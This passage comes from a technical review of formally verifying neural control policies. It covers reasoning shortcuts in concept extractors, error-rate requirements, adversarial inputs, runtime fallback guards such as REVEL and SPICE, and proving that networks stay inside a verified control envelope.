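| Unknown (union bound) | up to 100% |
| Independent across predicates and steps | 63% |
| All five wrong together, independent across steps | 18% |
| All five wrong together, throughout 1% of runs | 1% |

Consecutive camera images look alike, so real errors probably cluster. Clustering makes a wrong input less likely in any given run, but it makes the errors more dangerous, because a car can often recover from missing a pedestrian in one image but not from missing the same pedestrian in twenty images in a row.

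A wrong input doesn't always cause a crash, so these figures are upper bounds on the chance of failure rather than estimates of it. To keep the union bound at 1 percent over 1,000 steps, each predicate can be wrong at most once in 500,000 images. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.5 million independent test images per predicate, with no errors. The test images would also have to resemble those the car encounters, which depend partly on how the policy drives.

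An engineer needs separate rates for missed pedestrians and false alarms, because the overall error rate can be low even when an extractor misses every pedestrian. If pedestrians appear in 1 percent of images, an extractor that always outputs "no pedestrian" has an error rate of only 1 percent.

### The right decision for the wrong reason

Measuring any of these rates requires images in which someone has marked the pedestrians. Such labels are expensive, so developers often train the extractor only on the final decision. A neurosymbolic predictor, for example, combines a learned extractor with fixed logical rules. The extractor estimates the predicates, which this field usually calls concepts, and the rules turn them into a decision. Training corrects the extractor whenever the decision is wrong. Developers hope the rules will force each concept to take on its intended meaning.

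*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) showed that a model can reach the right decisions from wrong predicates, and called this a reasoning shortcut. The standard example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light still produces the right decision every time, so more training images don't correct the mistake.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of such shortcuts. In the example, the car must stop in three of the four possible situations. The extractor can report each of those three as any of the three without causing a wrong decision. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reporting that lead to correct decisions, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the extractor also reports green lights, and the car may go only when the light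 is green, not red, and the road is clear, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop". The same calculation then gives 7⁷ = 823,543 ways, only one of which is right.

The shortcut is harmless as long as the rule stays the same. If the car is proven to stop whenever the extractor reports a pedestrian or a red light, it also stops for real pedestrians and real red lights, because the extractor correctly detects when at least one of the two is present. But suppose the developers reuse the extractor in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. They prove that the ambulance never drives on while the extractor reports a pedestrian. The proof is correct, but the ambulance still drives at pedestrians because the extractor labels them as red lights.

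This is a worse version of the icy-road problem in the braking example, where a verifier working on the raw state would have found the crash. With images, the verifier can't find it because its only description of a pedestrian is the extractor's output. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same warning about verification that uses a third party's extractor to define the property's terms.

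### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of connecting a network to rules: one that calculates the decision from the concepts' probabilities, one that penalises violations during training, and one that replaces true and false with degrees of truth. In one task, the network saw two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum. Although the training data included every pair of digits, between 83 and 100 percent of the networks that learned to add almost perfectly also learned a shortcut. When the same small network read each digit separately, none did.

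Reading each digit separately did not ensure that the networks learned the digits correctly when the training data had gaps. In a second task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. The networks' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and account for both misses and false alarms, were 85 to 99 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. For example, a network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can get both sums right while reading the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4.

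The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as "obstacle" and "road clear", and four decisions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Training | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, with labels for decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with a reward for varied concept predictions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Rules, with labels for decisions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
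| The same, with the reward for variety | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels alone, rules added later | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Learned concepts plus extra unnamed ones, no fixed rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

With the rules and no concept labels, the network made better decisions than with the labels, but its concepts were much worse. Someone who chose a version by its driving decisions would have picked the wrong one to verify. Even the best concept scores are in the low sixties, far from the 1 percent error rate assumed above. Poor labels explain part of the low scores. For left turns, many images were labeled as lacking relevant concepts that were present, and every version with rules learned to report those concepts as absent.

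### What removes a shortcut

Shortcuts depend on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the design of the extractor. A remedy can target any of these.

When the rules treat two concepts alike, changing the rules can stop the extractor from confusing them. For example, adding the rule that a light is never red and green at once stops the extractor from reporting a pedestrian as a red light, provided that the data include pedestrians at green lights. The rules of addition can't be changed without teaching something other than addition, but a second task can help. When networks learned both the sum and the product of two digits, their concept scores rose to between 98 and 100, compared with about 0 for sums alone and 38 to 78 for products alone. The second task has to distinguish concepts that the first treats alike. Swapping 4 and 5 changes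 neither their sum nor their product, so another example is needed to distinguish them.

Using a separate network for each concept would remove all 26 shortcuts in the stop example if one network received only the part of the image showing the traffic light and the other only the part showing the road. Another program would first have to locate those parts, and it makes mistakes of its own.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a few may not be enough. On the task with 16 pairs of digits, concept labels alone left two of the three methods with concept scores below 1 and raised the third method's score to 22. Combined with the reward for variety, they raised the scores to 88, 42 and 99. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and the 21 concepts of the driving data have about 2.1 million combinations. The overview by Marconato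 and colleagues lists ten remedies. Four have been tried on the driving data, and none prevented all shortcuts.

A shortcut that can't be removed may still be detectable. One method, bears, trains five to ten extractors and rewards them for learning different concepts while still making correct decisions. One extractor may report pedestrians as red lights, and another may report red lights as pedestrians. Where the extractors disagree, the rules and the data don't determine what the concept means. The method needs no concept labels. A verifier could treat a disputed predicate as unknown and check the policy for both values, though this caution might well leave nothing provable.

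Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) check whether a second way of assigning meanings also satisfies all the constraints. If swapping two values in one valid assignment gives another, the constraints don't fix the meanings. Finding no such swap doesn't prove that the meanings are fixed, since a more complicated rearrangement may still work. Their program, which they tested on eight benchmark domains, adds constraints until only the intended meanings remain. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so the check may take exponential time on large problems, and finding the smallest set of added constraints that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard. The check may be manageable for a specification with a dozen predicates, and it would be sensible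 to run it before relying on those predicates in a proof.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a shortcut that doesn't involve confusing two concepts, in which an extractor satisfies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always classifying P as false. For example, an extractor that never detects a pedestrian satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, brake" in every image. The risk is greatest when labelled examples are scarce and the rules provide most of the training signal.

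### Scores with hidden information

A concept bottleneck model learns from concept labels and bases its decision only on the resulting concept scores. This prevents many shortcuts, but the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no answers, and they can carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, if the extractor and the policy train together, the extractor might learn to score a pedestrian 0.91 on a dry road and 0.93 on a wet one, and the policy might learn to brake earlier at 0.93, even though both scores match the label "pedestrian".

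If the policy receives scores instead of true-or-false values, a proof that considers only whether "pedestrian" is true would miss part of the policy's behaviour. The earlier argument about shared predicates also fails, because the policy may act differently in two states that agree on every predicate. Five true-or-false predicates give 32 possible inputs, while five scores between 0 and 1 with two decimals give about 10.5 billion. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the policy receives it fixes both problems, though the policy may perform worse without the extra information.

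The reverse problem can arise when the inputs really are yes-or-no answers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers often also allow values between 0 and 1, because listing the alternatives makes the proof take much more computation. The verifier may then report a failure that can't occur, as with the truck's one and a half packages.

The model in the last row of the driving table is designed to learn unnamed concepts alongside the 21 named ones, and it combines them all in a weighted sum. Its decisions scored 70.8, compared with 64.8 for the extractor that learned from concept labels alone. The unnamed concepts may explain the difference, but this model also used learned weights instead of fixed rules and had all its parts trained together, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

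### Images altered on purpose

An attacker can try to make the extractor fail rather than wait for a 1 percent error. Changes that people can't see in an image can alter a network's answer. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a car that fails to recognise pedestrians as a possible result, and they describe the problem as unresolved.

The usual property to verify is local robustness, which means that no change to the input image below a given size alters the network's output by more than a small amount. This would prevent an attacker from hiding a pedestrian with a small change, but only near the images that the verifier checked. It also doesn't show that the original output was right, since an extractor that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust.

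The verifier can instead allow for attacks when it checks the policy. With five predicates, an attacker who can flip at most one at each step can produce 6 possible inputs, including the correct one. An attacker who can flip up to two can produce 16, and one who can flip all five can produce all 32. The verifier would check the policy's action for each of these inputs, much as it would check neighbouring cells for a sensor with a bounded error. The extra computation is manageable, but a policy that passes may not be useful. If the attacker can always flip "a pedestrian is ahead" and no other input reveals the pedestrian, the policy's actions must be safe whether or not anyone is there, which probably means that it never drives.

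### Thirty-two numbers without names

Another approach is to drop named predicates and let training find a short list of numbers for the policy to read. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* for a simulated robot arm that works from camera images. Their main task was to put a bowl in a drawer and close it. They wanted to know how much the arm's commands change if its fixed camera shifts by up to 1 millimetre and 1 degree along each axis.

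Two large image networks turn images from two cameras into 1,024 numbers, and a learned layer reduces these to 32. A small policy network reads the 32 numbers, along with the arm's position and a code for the task, and outputs the next ten commands. Bounding the whole chain would take a lot of computation, and the bounds would be too loose to be useful. Huang and colleagues therefore froze the image networks and the learned layer, and verified only the policy network.

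To do so, they measured how far a camera shift can move the 32 numbers in 180 sampled states. They chose a limit of 0.240, which should cover the largest change among the 32 numbers in about 95 percent of states. During training, a program calculated an outer bound on all the commands the policy could give when each number varied by up to 0.240, and training penalised wide bounds.

The bound is rigorous for every set of 32 numbers within the limit, but the evidence that numbers computed from camera images stay within it is only statistical, and sometimes they don't. Huang and colleagues checked 100 new starting positions, with 16 states for each. Depending on the random seed, all 16 states stayed within the limit for 76 to 100 percent of the starting positions. If each state has a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit, the union bound guarantees only a 20 percent chance that all 16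 do, and independent errors would give 44 percent. The observed rates are higher, which suggests that the errors cluster. This makes sense because all 16 states share one camera shift.

For the final guarantee, Huang and colleagues therefore measured the commands directly. They took 200 starting positions, drew one random camera shift for each, and recorded the largest change in any command over the 16 states. The second-largest of the 200 results is the guaranteed limit. If a new starting position and shift are drawn from the same distribution as the first 200, the new result is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 199/201, or just over 99 percent. This method, called split conformal calibration, works for any policy, however large or opaque.

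The special training made the policy steadier. The limit estimated by sampling had a median of 0.111 over three training runs, in the units of the arm's commands, compared with 0.191 for ordinary training and 0.138 for training against an attacker. The rigorous bound was around 2 units, compared with hundreds for the other training methods, but it was still much looser than the sampled limit and therefore less useful.

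The guarantee covers small, random shifts of one camera. It doesn't cover larger shifts, shifts that an attacker chooses or different lighting, and it leaves out the command that opens and closes the gripper. It compares commands in states recorded in advance, so it doesn't limit how far the arm may drift over a whole run, where each changed command leads to a new state. It also concerns only the difference from what the arm would have done with a perfectly placed camera, so a policy that would knock over the bowl even with that camera can still satisfy it.

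With the input shortened to 32 numbers, the arm succeeded in roughly nine in ten attempts, compared with at most half when Huang and colleagues applied the same training directly to the 1,024 numbers. Since the 32 numbers don't come from a specification, this is more evidence that a smaller input can make verification easier whatever its source. In a test of ten tasks, however, the method's policies reached the required 85 percent success rate on only three, while the comparison policies reached it on only one.

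However, nobody can state a requirement in terms of these inputs. "The drawer is open" or "a hand is in the way" may correspond to one region in the space of 32 numbers, to many scattered regions or to none. A verifier can't check a rule about hands, and an engineer can't trace a failed check to a recognisable cause. When the rules change, only new tests can show whether the numbers still contain what the policy needs. Unnamed numbers do avoid the risk of a wrong label, such as "pedestrian" on an input that actually detects red lights.

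## Guards placed around a network instead of in its input

A policy can satisfy a safety specification without taking the specification's predicates as inputs. The network can keep its raw inputs while something outside it applies the specification's conditions to its actions. One way is to check each action while the system runs and replace it if it might be unsafe. Another is to prove before deployment that the network only picks actions from a set already known to be safe.

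### A fallback controller and its invariant

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) introduced REVEL, a program that keeps a network safe even during training. Its policy combines a neural network f, a simple controller g and an inductive invariant φ that g preserves. In state s, the policy works as follows:

if every state that f(s) might lead to satisfies φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s).

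The run starts in a state that satisfies φ. After that, either the check has confirmed that φ will still hold, or g acts and preserves it. The system therefore never leaves φ, which contains no failure states. This is true whatever f is, so the network can be any size.

A guard must check more than whether the next state is a failure, as the earlier braking car shows. With d ≥ v²/2a as the invariant, the check fails at 50 metres and 20 metres per second, because another second at that speed would leave too little room to stop. The fallback brakes for two seconds, which leaves the car 20 metres away at 10 metres per second. Another second at that speed is safe, so the network gets control back.

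REVEL starts with a controller written and verified by hand. It uses this controller as a guard while training the network, then fits a new piecewise linear controller to the trained network and verifies that controller to get a new invariant. Then it repeats the process with the new controller as the guard. REVEL never verifies the network itself, because doing so repeatedly during training would take too much computation. A poor fit can't make the system unsafe, because REVEL verifies each new controller before relying on it.

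On ten benchmarks, REVEL kept training safe in many cases where constrained policy optimization, which limits violations only on average, did not. It also found better policies than earlier verified methods. However, its proofs cover only runs of limited length. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, questioned the need for a known worst-case model and a handwritten first controller. One noticed that a version that never updated its fallback did better than REVEL on Mountain Car.

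The same reviewer asked how often the network's own action is used. The paper has only a theoretical bound on this, not a measurement.

### How often the fallback acts

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements for an older system of the same form. The method starts from a trained network and searches for a simple program that imitates it and that a solver can prove safe. For keeping a pendulum upright, the program is one line that sets the push to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the turning speed. The solver looks for an invariant in the form of a polynomial inequality, usually of degree four. If it can't find one that covers all start states, the method divides those states into groups and looks for a program and an invariant for each group.

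Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. On seven tasks, the network never failed and the fallback never acted. The table shows five of the other eight tasks, and its last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

| Task | Failures without fallback | Fallback actions in 5 million steps | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, network with fallback | Steps to settle, fallback alone |
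|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Cartpole | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The fallback prevented every failure. Even on the oscillator, it acted in less than 2 percent of steps, and on the pendulum it acted in about one of every 77,000. The network was still useful because the fallback alone took up to three and a half times as long to settle.

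These rates may not carry over to other networks. In another pendulum experiment, also with invariants of degree four, Zhu and colleagues counted 40,542 interventions instead of 65. The rates are also for networks that had finished training. REVEL's fallback is used with networks that are still learning, so it probably acts more often, at least at first.

Some interventions are unnecessary because the invariant usually leaves out some states from which the system could still recover, and the fallback acts whenever the network's action would take the system into one of them. On the oscillator, 74 percent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. Polynomials of higher degree can describe a larger safe region, but they take longer to evaluate. Going from degree four to degree eight on the self-driving task reduced interventions by only 4 percent and raised the extra computing time from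 7 to 27 percent.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the polynomial with a much simpler test. Its guard for a quadcopter calculates what a verified linear controller would do and overrides the network if the two commands differ by more than 0.59. The older method's guard for the quadcopter evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms. On eight control systems, the new guards corrected all unsafe commands, with about a third fewer interventions and less than half the added running time than the older ones. The linear controller's safety proof must hold even when every command is off by up to 0.59.

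### Guards without a known model

REVEL and the guards of Zhu and colleagues predict the next state at every step, so they need a model of the system. The guard of Shi and colleagues makes no such prediction, but verifying its linear controller still requires a model. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, learn the model during training instead. Their method, SPICE, approximates the learned model near the current state with a linear one and works backwards from the safety condition, as Dijkstra did for programs.

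One example in the SPICE paper is a car with a speed limit of 1 and a current speed of 0.9. In each step, the speed changes by 0.1 times the chosen acceleration, plus an unknown error of up to 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps, the first acceleration must be at most 0.9 and the two accelerations must add up to at most 0.8. If the network proposes an acceleration of 1, SPICE changes it to 0.9, which is safe if the car then slows down slightly. SPICE uses the nearest action that leaves a safe way to continue, rather than switching to a separate fallback controller.

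SPICE had far fewer safety violations on average than methods that use a neural network to predict danger, and it performed comparably. But it only limits the probability of failure, because the learned model may be wrong. The first round of training has no model yet, so the network acts without a guard.

### Proving that the network stays inside an envelope

A runtime guard must work for as long as the system runs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead check the network before deployment. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state. Someone has to prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a computer's separate decisions and the continuous motion between them.

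The running example is a car approaching another car that drives at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed if the gap is larger than u²/2b + uT, where u is the speed at which the gap is closing, b is the braking power and T is the longest time between decisions. With a stationary obstacle and T = 1, this is the predicate d ≥ v²/2a + v from the braking example, except that the inequality is strict here. The envelope allows other accelerations if the car could still stop in time after T seconds.

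VerSAILLE turns the envelope into the property that, in every state satisfying the invariant, the network's action is one the envelope allows. This property concerns a single decision, so the query needs only one copy of the network. It still implies safety for runs of any length, because the envelope's proof already covers every step the network can take.

The network can still use its exact inputs to choose among the allowed actions. By the same rule, the braking car at 50 metres and 20 metres per second must slow down by at least about 2.4 metres per second every second, and it can manage up to 5. The network can choose any rate in between, for example to make the ride more comfortable.

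However, a safe network can fail this test, because the envelope may forbid harmless actions and because the test covers every state in the invariant, including states the network would never reach. Policy predicate abstraction excludes many of those states by following the network's own transitions, but it needs a great many queries.

### Handling curved conditions

The envelope contains terms such as u², while most solvers for neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second program, Mosaic, which works in three steps:

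1. It encloses each curve between straight segments and divides the input space into regions, so that the solver doesn't have to analyze the same region repeatedly.
2. A linear solver finds all the areas where the network might break the rule. Within each area, the network is a single linear function.
3. An SMT solver checks the exact curved condition in each area. It has to deal with only a few input variables and none of the neurons.

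The last step removes false alarms caused by the straight segments. Dividing up the space also matters, because writing out all the alternatives for one aircraft network could have produced 39 trillion combinations, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

### Cars, aircraft and a Zeppelin

The checks of three cruise control networks took between 47 and 300 seconds. A network with four layers of 64 neurons chose unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the practice runs in the unsafe areas the check had found. After two rounds, the network was safe everywhere except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over.

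For comparison, they used 0.009 percent of the same states to test four verifiers that follow the car and the network together. Only one produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and showed that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds. Mosaic took 124 seconds to check the retrained network on all the states, with no limit on how long the car drives. These times don't include finding the envelope and proving it safe, but that proof can be reused whenever the network changes.

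The largest test used networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used. With the other aircraft in level flight, the check proved two of the eight cases safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their unsafe areas took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one example, the network advised the pilot to climb and then reversed that advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two safety proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and the networks they cover are still unsafe in some situations where the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

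A network that steered a Zeppelin through gusts had completed 30,000 simulated steps without a crash. A 4.1-hour check then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. Simulation had missed them because they cause trouble only after very unlikely sequences of gusts.

### Compared with predicate inputs

| | Predicates as inputs | Fallback at run time | Envelope checked in advance |
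|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must supply | Useful predicates, and a model for the verifier | A model, an invariant and a controller that preserves it | A model, an envelope and its safety proof |
| What the system computes at each step | The predicates and the network's action | The network's action and a safety check, usually whether the possible next states satisfy the invariant | The network's action |
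| What the network can distinguish | Only states that differ in some predicate | Any states with different raw inputs | Any states with different raw inputs |
| What a finished proof shows about the network | It never causes a failure | Nothing | It always stays inside the envelope |

Both alternatives still require finding the right predicate. The braking car needs d ≥ v²/2a whether the condition is an input, a runtime check or part of an envelope, and the car's specification doesn't contain it. The predicates from a typical specification would therefore also be too weak for a guard, although a solver can sometimes find the missing invariant, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

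A guard makes it easier to change the requirement later. Zhu and colleagues took a network trained to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees and lowered the limit to 30. The network then failed 41 times in 1,000 runs. They built a new guard without retraining the network, and the guard prevented all 41 failures by overriding 414 of five million decisions. With an envelope, engineers would have to prove a new envelope safe, check the network again, and train it further if it failed the check. A policy with predicate inputs might need new inputs as well.

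The runtime guard is also the only one of the three designs that works for a network too large to verify. Manganaris and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also makes them hard to trust. The 270 neurons of the aircraft networks were near the limit for this kind of proof in 2024, and Teuber and colleagues had trouble finding more networks safe enough to be worth verifying. A guard could in principle protect a policy of any size that works from camera images. But it would still need reliable measurements of distance and speed, so the problem of the predicate extractor would move from the policy to the guard.

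None of these studies compares its method with a policy that reads predicates. Shi and colleagues compare guards with other guards, Teuber and colleagues compare verifiers, and Putrich and colleagues compare different inputs. Cruise control would be a natural choice for a direct comparison, since the teams of Ashok, Kresse and Teuber all use a version of it. The comparison would need a single shared model, because the front car can brake in the dtControl version but drives at constant speed in the VerSAILLE one.
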